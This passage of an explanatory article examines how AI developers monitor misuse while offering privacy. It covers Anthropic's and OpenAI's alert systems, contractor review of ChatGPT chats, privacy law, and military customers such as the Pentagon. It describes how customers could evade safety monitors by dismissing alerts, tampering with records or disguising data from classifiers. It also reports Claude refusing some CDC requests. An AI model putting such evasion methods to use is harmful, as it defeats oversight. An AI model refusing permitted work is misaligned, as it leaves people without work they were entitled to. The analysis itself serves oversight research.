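The two newer designs are much closer to each other than to the June rule. Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's position.

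### What "zero" leaves out

Under both the June rule and EFS, someone still keeps the data. Before June, a bank with ZDR could send a prompt to Claude and keep no copy anywhere. Under EFS it has to store the exchange for 30 days, and hackers could steal that record or a court could order the bank to hand it over. The bank is better off than under the June rule because it controls the storage. Its employees and customers may be slightly worse off than under the original ZDR, because a record of what they wrote now exists.

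Employees also face new scrutiny, because when the software flags something a worker asks Claude, the alert goes to their employer. A worker who has done nothing wrong could find this more uncomfortable than a review by a stranger at Anthropic who has no influence over their career. The developers make their privacy promises to the business, which decides what to tell its staff.

Gogia pointed out that ZDR also shifts the work of investigating to customers rather than removing it. A large bank has a security team that can look into an alert on a Saturday night, but a small company that qualifies for ZDR may have nobody who can tell an attack from a programming exercise.

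The promise that staff cannot read the content also has to be verifiable. Software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, so even a customer who holds the keys depends on the software doing only what the developer claims. Gogia considered the technology entirely feasible and thought verification was the hard part.

One solution is remote attestation, in which a computer gives an outsider cryptographic proof of what software it is running. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, recommends this and related methods because they give stronger guarantees than a written policy. The talk also lists problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Customers have to check the scanning program again each time OpenAI changes it, and OpenAI has to change it often because attackers adapt.

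OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. The model would run in sealed hardware, with controls that customers can verify. On 25 November, Sam Altman announced a test with a small group of customers, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). OpenAI has not announced a price. If this works, customers will not have to trust OpenAI as much, though the scanning software will still have to send an alert when it finds something.

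### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the attacker is an outsider. If a thief steals a retailer's login details and uses the account to write malware, the retailer wants to stop the thief, knows which of its employees should be using the account, and can cancel the stolen details within minutes. It may do this better than Anthropic could. Much the same is true when an AI agent breaks into a database nobody asked it to touch.

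A dishonest employee is a harder case. The security team will probably investigate an alert about a clerk in the accounts department. But a dishonest member of the security team could receive the alert about their own behaviour, close it as a false alarm and learn what to avoid next time.

The arrangement is weakest when the company is responsible for the misuse. If a consultancy hacked its clients' competitors on its owner's orders, an alert would go to people who already knew about the attacks and wanted them to continue.

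If the biology platform described earlier had qualified for EFS, it would have received the alerts about its own users, and its operator, who hid scientists' requests behind a zero-retention service, would probably have ignored them. If the EFS customer had instead been the company that sold the platform access, honest staff there might have noticed and cut the platform off. EFS could therefore help against attackers who hide behind a legitimate business, but it depends on Anthropic correctly judging which businesses are legitimate.

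OpenAI has the clearer answer to this problem. It receives the category and severity of each alert whatever the customer does, so a dishonest customer cannot hide an alert or stop OpenAI from acting on it. But OpenAI then has to decide whether to suspend a paying customer without seeing what the customer did. If it asks for an explanation, a guilty customer can send a misleading selection of conversations. Refusing to send any is also poor evidence of guilt, because an innocent customer, such as a law firm, may be legally unable to share them.

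Anthropic answers that it chooses who is eligible for EFS and that its real-time filters and usage policy still apply. The filters would block many of a dishonest consultancy's requests whether or not anyone reviewed them. Anthropic also receives an alert, according to Metz, though the customer decides how to respond. In its September announcement, Anthropic did not explain what it would do if a customer kept dismissing serious alerts.

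Both companies could learn from repeated alerts even if they could not read the conversations. One severe alert about hacking might be a mistake, but ten in a month would be suspicious if the customer called each one a false alarm. A developer could require better evidence from such a customer or move it back to ordinary retention. The developer would need to avoid punishing security firms, whose honest work produces many of the same alerts.

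A customer that controls the storage and the keys might also be able to interfere with the evidence by deleting records before the next scan or stopping the software from reading them. A developer could guard against this by checking that the number of stored records matches the number of requests it has processed. Neither company described such a check in its announcement.

Another option is to let someone who works for neither company read the flagged conversation. A bank might accept a reviewer whom its regulator has cleared to see confidential information, and a law firm might accept an outside lawyer bound by professional secrecy. Scott DePasquale, who runs the banks' risk centre, said in a statement Anthropic published with its September announcement that eight of the centre's members had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". The beta rules out review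 by staff of Anthropic or the cloud companies, but an independent reviewer could still help when a customer and a developer disagree about a severe alert.

Without someone like this, the new systems give developers a convenient excuse for not knowing about misuse by their most valuable customers. Developers already had little commercial incentive to investigate a large customer, and after Tumbler Ridge they know that a flagged conversation can become evidence against them in court. A developer that sees only an alert's category and severity can more plausibly claim that it did not understand the danger. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic designed its system for this purpose, and customers had good reasons to ask for more privacy. But one useful measure of a developer's good faith is how often it has acted on an alert against a large customer's wishes, and the companies could publish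 that number without revealing anything about the conversations.

These limits also affect referrals to the police. If an employee uses a company's Claude account to plan a shooting, and the company uses EFS, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored messages and call the police. The employer might call them if it saw the messages, but the announced purposes of EFS concern hacking, biology and stolen login details, so the employer might never receive an alert about the threat.

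### Consumers

Neither company has offered these protections to people with personal accounts. Axios reported that OpenAI's ZDR does not apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Private Safety Processing does not apply to them either, and Anthropic has not changed its consumer plans. A person who tells Claude about a divorce therefore has less protection from Anthropic than a bank that uses Claude to draft a press release, and Anthropic employees may read the person's conversation if the system flags it.

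Some of this has practical reasons. Most people don't have a cloud account for storing encrypted logs, and they expect a chat app to save their conversations. Developers also know less about consumers than about a bank with a signed contract, so they have more reason to monitor consumers. And if OpenAI sent the full alert only to the customer, a consumer planning a murder would be the only person who could read the alert about it.

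But these reasons do not rule out every improvement. A developer could let consumers hold their own keys for conversations that its systems have not flagged, or tell them when an employee has read a conversation. Developers could also offer sealed hardware to consumers. Apple uses a similar approach to process Siri requests in the cloud, iXBT notes, and anyone with a recent iPhone can use Siri. Large businesses got more privacy partly because they could threaten to take their money elsewhere, and they negotiated through security chiefs and lawyers who knew what to ask for. Individual users have no comparable way to bargain with OpenAI or Anthropic.

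## People who read users' chats: Project Lily and privacy law

OpenAI also pays people to read consumers' ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's answers, for purposes unrelated to misuse. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media revealed that hundreds of contractors were doing this work in a programme codenamed Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. Two users sued OpenAI two days after it was published.

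An employee checking for a planned shooting and a contractor checking for too many emojis may read the same conversation. A user might accept the first kind of reading but object to the second, and much of the legal argument is about whether permission for one covers the other.

### What the contractors see

According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer reads a conversation, summarises what the user wanted, and rates several versions of ChatGPT's answer from one to seven. Reviewers mark down flattery, emojis and "AI-speak". They also look for answers in which ChatGPT pretends to be a person. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not that it likes something "as a chef". Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts.

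This work can make ChatGPT safer as well as more pleasant. Several lawsuits allege that an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides by agreeing with them too readily, and reviewers can help correct this by giving flattering replies lower ratings. Unlike OpenAI's safety staff, who judge users, these reviewers judge the chatbot.

The contractors do not see usernames. Before they get a conversation, a model called Privacy Filter is meant to remove names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI admits the filter can miss unusual identifying details, or details that are revealing only in context, particularly in short conversations. Each conversation comes with a "user memories summary", which can include what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live.

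Suppose Ruth, the nurse in the Clio example, had asked ChatGPT for help with her letter about mould. The filter might remove her name and address, but a reviewer could still learn from the letter and the summary together that she was a nurse near Ludlow with an asthmatic son, and a neighbour could recognise her from that. Project Lily would protect her less than Clio's research runs, because it requires someone to see the conversation.

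The leak is evidence of the risk, because some real prompts reached a journalist. An outside firm, Crossing Hurdles, recruits some of the reviewers, and Mercor, an AI-training company, handles their pay. Meta stopped working with Mercor in April after a data breach there that was unrelated to Project Lily.

### What users knew

404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI answered only after the story appeared, pointing to a page stating that humans may review content to "improve model performance". OpenAI had thus disclosed the practice, but not prominently. Elsewhere, its website discussed human review mainly in connection with safety and rule violations, IBTimes Australia reports. A user who read only those pages could conclude that nobody would read an ordinary conversation.

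The setting that makes conversations available for this review is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off for business and education accounts. If a user turns it off, earlier conversations remain eligible. Tom's Hardware warns that deleting them may not help either, because a copy may already be in a dataset.

Anthropic confirmed that people also read Claude conversations to improve its models, but only those of users who have its "Help improve our AI models" setting switched on. It first removes account identifiers, including email addresses, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. IBTimes Australia says users opt into the setting, while Tom's Hardware says such settings are on by default in every chatbot it could think of. Both have some basis, because Anthropic asked its existing users to choose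 in August 2025, but the switch it showed them was already on, so they could agree without touching it.

Google tells Gemini users more directly that humans review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but lets them see some when they work on personalising its AI. OpenAI's practice is therefore fairly ordinary for the industry, but its disclosure was worse than Google's.

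Most ChatGPT users probably did not know that contractors were reading chats. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. In some of the conversations 404 Media saw, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote confidential. This evidence is suggestive, but one worker's guess and a leaked sample cannot show how many users know. A 2023 Pew Research Center survey found that 56% of American adults frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them. The survey was not about chatbots, but it suggests that a line in a policy informs only a minority of the people who accept it.

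OpenAI has also encouraged users to expect privacy. In November 2025 the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, was demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI was resisting. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) described users' data as "among the most sensitive information in your digital life". OpenAI had good reasons to resist, but a reader of the statement would hardly have guessed that contractors might be rating those conversations.

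### Keeping safety and improvement apart

The two kinds of review need different rules because they serve different people.

| | Review to stop misuse | Review to improve answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Possible victims, other users and the developer | Future users and the developer |
| Which conversations | Mostly those that a system has flagged | Ordinary ones |
| Does the reader need to know whose account it is? | Often, to ban or report someone | No |
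| Could users refuse without defeating the purpose? | No, because attackers would refuse | Yes, if enough others agreed |

The last row is the most important. A developer cannot let users opt out of a search for attackers, but it could improve its model using conversations from volunteers or from people it pays. Volunteers might differ from other users, and paid conversations would be less natural, but avoiding these drawbacks is a much weaker reason to read a user's account of her divorce than the possibility that someone is about to be killed.

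At OpenAI, the privacy setting controls review for improvement but not review for safety. Project Lily is also separate from the manual safety checks, and its contractors cannot look up a username. This separation would be harder to maintain if a contractor read what looked like a plan for a shooting, because most people would want the contractor to pass it on. But if contractors did this routinely, Project Lily would become a second search for dangerous users, among people no safety system had flagged.

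Anthropic's September 2025 privacy policy allowed it to use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research", even if the user had opted out of model training. A developer has to learn from flagged conversations to improve its classifiers. However, if a classifier mistook a novelist's chapter for a threat, the company could use the chapter in these ways despite the novelist's opt-out. "Safety research" could also cover much of an AI company's work.

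### What American law allows

The main federal law is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part, the Wiretap Act, restricts intercepting communications in transit. An exception lets a communications provider's employees intercept messages when this is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the company's rights or property. If this exception covers chatbots, looking for stolen accounts or hacking should fit it fairly well. Rating answers for flattery is harder to justify as protection. OpenAI could argue that checking quality is part of providing the service, and the Act does let telephone companies monitor calls at random for "service quality control checks".

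Consent is the other main justification. Under federal law one party's consent is usually enough. OpenAI can argue that it is a party to every ChatGPT conversation, since the user is writing to its product, and that its own consent would therefore be enough. California is stricter and requires everyone's consent to record a confidential communication.

A 2013 case about Gmail shows why it matters what a company reads messages for. Google was scanning emails to choose advertisements, and argued that this was an ordinary part of its business and that users had agreed to it. Its terms said that it might screen content for objectionable material. Lucy Koh, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case. She held that users who agreed to screening for objectionable material had not thereby agreed to scanning for advertising, and that the exception for ordinary business covered only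 interceptions connected to running an email service. Another judge in the same court read that exception more broadly later that year, so its scope remained unsettled.

The plaintiffs in the Project Lily case could make much the same argument. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI misled users about their privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. If users mostly learned about human review from pages on safety, they may not have agreed to review for other purposes. But in 2014 Koh refused to let the Gmail plaintiffs sue as a class, because different users had seen different disclosures and so might have consented to different things. OpenAI could say the same about people who had read its help page.

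OpenAI's defence in another privacy case suggests how it might answer. A user in southern California accuses it of disclosing her queries to Meta and Google, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hit With Class Action Lawsuit* lists claims under the federal Act, California's Invasion of Privacy Act and the state's constitution. In August, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that she had accepted terms and a privacy policy that "expressly inform users" that their prompts may go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Contractors are arguably third parties too, but a court would still have to decide whether an ordinary user would understand from such wording that people rate private conversations for style.

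This defence might not work against children. El Cronista's *If you used ChatGPT before turning 18* reports that a Hawaii parent sued OpenAI in October on behalf of a 12-year-old and a 16-year-old. The parent argues that California law makes OpenAI's terms void for anyone who accepted them as a minor. If the parent is right, OpenAI cannot rely on those terms to show that a child consented.

Other cases depend on who counts as an outsider to the conversation. When a shopper uses a retailer's chat window, the software company behind it also receives the messages. Ruddie reports in *Chatbot privacy lawsuits*, written for a firm that sells compliance services, that courts have reached different results. Some claims failed because the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had intercepted a message in transit, or that the software company was acting independently of the retailer. Others survived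 because the company allegedly did more than record the conversation for its client. In August 2026 a court let a federal claim continue against Otter.ai, an AI assistant that attends meetings.

Project Lily's contractors work on OpenAI's behalf and presumably read stored conversations, so a wiretapping claim against OpenAI could fail for either reason. A developer may be more exposed to such a claim when it monitors API traffic. Someone using a bank's chatbot, for example, thinks she is writing to the bank, and the developer is the outsider. If the developer only filters messages for the bank, it looks like a tool the bank is using. If it also keeps them to study misuse by other customers, it looks more like an independent listener, even though its purpose is safety.

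The other part of the 1986 law, the Stored Communications Act, lets a provider look at messages in its own storage but limits whom it may share them with. The exceptions include sharing with consent, to protect the provider, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life. It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the judge found in December that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it does not, the exceptions matter less, because OpenAI would not be subject to the limits.

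### When a company searches for the government

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not from searches by a private company acting for its own reasons. A company can become the government's agent if officials direct or encourage the search. If the FBI asked Anthropic to watch a particular user's conversations, a court might well treat the monitoring as the FBI's own search and ask whether there was a warrant. A law that required developers to scan every conversation would raise the same problem.

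When a company finds something on its own initiative and gives it to the police, the police can usually examine what the company's employees have already seen, but may need a warrant to go further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known images of child sexual abuse, but no Google employee had opened the files. A federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open them. Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case the year before.

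A classifier's judgement that a conversation sounds violent is much less certain than a match with a known image. So if nobody at the company had read a flagged conversation, the police would have a weaker argument for opening it without a warrant than they would for a matched image. Human review can protect a user from a mistaken referral, but it may also allow the police to read the conversation without a warrant.

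All this assumes that users have a constitutional right to privacy in their chats. Courts have recognised one for the contents of emails, and people tell chatbots things at least as personal. But prosecutors could argue that someone who agrees to let a company's contractors read a conversation cannot expect it to stay private. If courts accepted that argument, reading chats to improve a product might weaken users' protection against the police.

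### What European law requires

In Europe, the GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. For monitoring, a developer would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". It must then show that its interest is genuine, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the user's interests do not outweigh its own. Users' reasonable expectations affect this balance, so Project Lily would be easier to defend if more users knew about it. If a user objects, the developer must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Preventing an attack could easily be such a ground, unlike reducing the number of emojis. Monitoring conversations about health or religion needs a stronger justification, which is the difficulty Javadi and colleagues identified in 2020.

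The GDPR also lets a company use personal data only for the purposes it specified when it collected the data, or for compatible ones. A developer that kept conversations only to investigate abuse could not simply give them to the team that improves its chatbot. It could specify both purposes from the start, but would then need a legal basis for each.

A company must tell people who will receive their data, even if it removes their names first. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU body had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The EU's top court held that the body had to inform people when it collected their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) applies this to OpenAI, which would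 have had to inform users before any contractor saw a prompt. The case was about the rules for EU institutions, but these closely match the GDPR. The ruling does not settle whether OpenAI's help page was enough. The GDPR requires such information to be clear and easy to find, so the page's obscurity counts against OpenAI.

Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for using personal data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the fine shows one regulator's interpretation of the law, not settled law.

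The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when a contract requires them, and the person can usually demand human review. Blocking one prompt is probably not serious enough to count, though automatically banning a translator who depends on ChatGPT for her living might be. The courts have not settled which chatbot decisions qualify.

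This rule might still apply to a developer that leaves the decision to somebody else. In 2023 the EU's top court held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply if a developer's software scored an employee as a likely hacker and her employer dismissed her largely because of the score. Under EFS or Private Safety Processing, nobody at the developer could read the conversation to tell her whether the score was wrong.

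## Military customers: Microsoft in Israel, Anthropic and OpenAI at the Pentagon

Individual users can do little about a developer's monitoring except change a setting or sue, but armies and intelligence agencies can refuse it. They have good reason to refuse, because a supplier's employee who read their requests might learn about secret operations. However, they can also do more harm than almost any other customer, and a supplier that cannot see their requests is unlikely to notice if one of them breaks its rules.

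In 2025 Microsoft twice investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud and reached different conclusions. In February 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over two limits it had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day, and OpenAI says it can check for itself whether the military respects its limits.

### Microsoft's first review

Early in 2025, journalists reported that the Israeli military was relying on Microsoft's Azure cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. Some Microsoft employees protested. Several interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, the company's head of AI (Combs, 2025, *Microsoft Gaza accusations*). Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to help.

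In May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged that it had sold advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, according to Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025). It said it had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. But Microsoft (2025) also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

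The review missed data stored on Microsoft's own servers, so these blind spots do not explain the omission. On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit similar to America's National Security Agency (NSA), was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Microsoft's engineers had helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

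Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military said Microsoft was not, and had never been, working with it on storing or processing data.

### The second review

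Nine days after the story appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft's president wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the lawyers and the company examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open any of the ministry's files. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

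Records like these can show how much data a customer stores, where it is and when it grew, but not what is in it. Thousands of terabytes could be phone calls, drone footage or backups. The Guardian had named a unit, a country and a type of file, so the investigators could check whether the records fitted a specific claim, but they could not confirm that the files contained civilians' calls. Microsoft therefore gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. This is a sensible way for a supplier to act on strong suspicion without reading the customer's data, because the customer can choose to open the files itself.

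Microsoft has not fully explained why its first review missed all this. Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". That can only be part of the reason, because the documents leaked to the Guardian were Microsoft's own, and the second review found its evidence in Microsoft's business records, at least some of which must have existed in May.

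The first review may have been too narrow, since reviewers looking for technology that harmed people in Gaza might have paid little attention to a large storage account in the Netherlands. Some employees who could have helped may also have kept quiet. An intelligence source told +972 that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the files were, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft has since decided to re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. One possible reason is that secrecy rules had kept its Israeli staff from telling headquarters what they knew, though Microsoft did not say so.

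Microsoft also had little commercial reason to search hard. According to the leaked documents, it expected in 2023 that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. There is no evidence that this influenced the review.

### What the pressure achieved

Microsoft acted against a large customer only after other people had done much of the investigating. Employees' protests helped bring about the first review, and sources inside the company helped the reporters whose story led to the second. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million of shares also asked Microsoft to review how it dealt with customers who misused its AI. A dozen of the protesting employees were fired or arrested, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance*.

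Microsoft's cut-off probably did little to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's story, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions about this.

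Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) called the decision "an important first step". No Azure for Apartheid, a group of employees and their supporters, objected that Microsoft had disabled a few services for one unit and left most of its contract with the military in place, according to a Verge article that TechYes republished.

Microsoft has since published a final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left Covington's findings unchanged. The company promised stricter human-rights checks before it signs national-security contracts, and further reviews when a project or the political situation changes. It will also give employees more guidance, and has opened a channel for reporting misuse anonymously. None of this requires Microsoft to read a customer's files. The channel could be the most useful measure, since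 people inside the company apparently knew enough to tell reporters. However, colleagues of the fired protesters may hesitate to use it.

The report gives outsiders much less information than Covington had. It does not specify which of the Guardian's claims the lawyers could not support, or who at Microsoft knew what the unit was storing.

### What Anthropic could see

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed, for example, offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

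Anthropic could see almost nothing of how the military used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov's monitoring system gave prompts a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. Claude Gov did not even send Anthropic alerts, unlike Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's later system for business customers.

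Anthropic could shape a model's behaviour through training before delivering it. After that, it had to rely on the Pentagon to follow the two prohibitions. If an agency had used Claude to track thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a contractor, a whistleblower or a newspaper. Its public promise that Claude would not be used in these ways was therefore much weaker than it may have sounded.

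Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael nevertheless listed the episode among his reasons for considering Anthropic a greater risk. His concern is understandable, because an army cannot have a supplier reconsidering its support during an operation. But a supplier with no logs has few ways besides asking to find out whether a customer is keeping to the terms.

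### The government's case

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to add an "any lawful use" clause to its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and weapons. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

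The government mainly argues that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president and Congress, and Congress writes the laws that bind the military and funds it. Courts, congressional committees and inspectors general can examine what the military does, sometimes in secret. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and they know much less than commanders about a given operation. If every supplier set its own limits, what American forces could do might depend on whose software they were using.

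Reliability is a separate concern, because a model that refuses a task during a battle could get people killed, even if its developer meant well. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and there is no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result, but soldiers under fire would have less time to wait. Michael also said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, the Pentagon had good reason to reject that arrangement.

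Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government's position. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the military faces too much uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate weapons without human control, and that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. For example, a government might be allowed to buy location records that few people would have time to read, and a model could turn them into a detailed account of millions of people's lives. The word "lawful" would then cover surveillance that legislators had never considered.

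In a democracy, it is usually up to Congress to update an outdated law, which supports the government's case. But companies can normally choose what they sell, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The principle that elected officials should decide gives the Pentagon a strong reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and go elsewhere. It was harder to decide whether the law also let the Pentagon bar Anthropic from other contractors' military work, and two courts have reached different answers.

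### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation separately. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic might have secret access to models in use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's public criticism. Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also noted that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" in contract talks on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation.

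On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. The two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently.

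For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges did not need to find that the company could interfere with a model in use, a claim the government had abandoned. Evidence in the California case suggests that a secret change would be difficult. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. But tests cannot cover every situation, so the Pentagon could still worry that a new model might refuse something important. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

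The ruling could discourage monitoring. If training a model to refuse a task is manipulation, then using a filter to block the task looks very similar, and the developer can change a filter much more easily. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the Pentagon might decide that it is safest to record activity without blocking it, or not to monitor at all.

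On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

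The designation stands for now. Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This seems to conflict with RedState's account of the appeals case, in which Anthropic did permit weapons development.

### OpenAI's agreement

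OpenAI accepted the contract wording that Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three things the company will not allow: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" score. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects these limits.

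The models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates. OpenAI can also run classifiers on the military's use and update them. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". If the Pentagon broke the contract, OpenAI could end it. OpenAI argued that this arrangement gave better protection than other developers had, because those developers relied mainly on usage policies. Facts that later came out in the California case support this criticism as it applies to Anthropic.

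In a memo to his staff on 27 February, which The Information published, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "straight up lies". He was writing about a competitor hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with his own company, so his opinion is weak evidence by itself. But the safeguards are limited by the information available to a classifier.

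Suppose an analyst uploads a million phone locations and asks which phones are often found together. A classifier could detect the size of the request, and perhaps that the places are in Ohio. If the analyst has removed the place names and shifted the coordinates, it might detect very little. Its output also could not show whether a court had approved the search. A researcher with a security clearance could ask about that, but would depend on the department for the answer.

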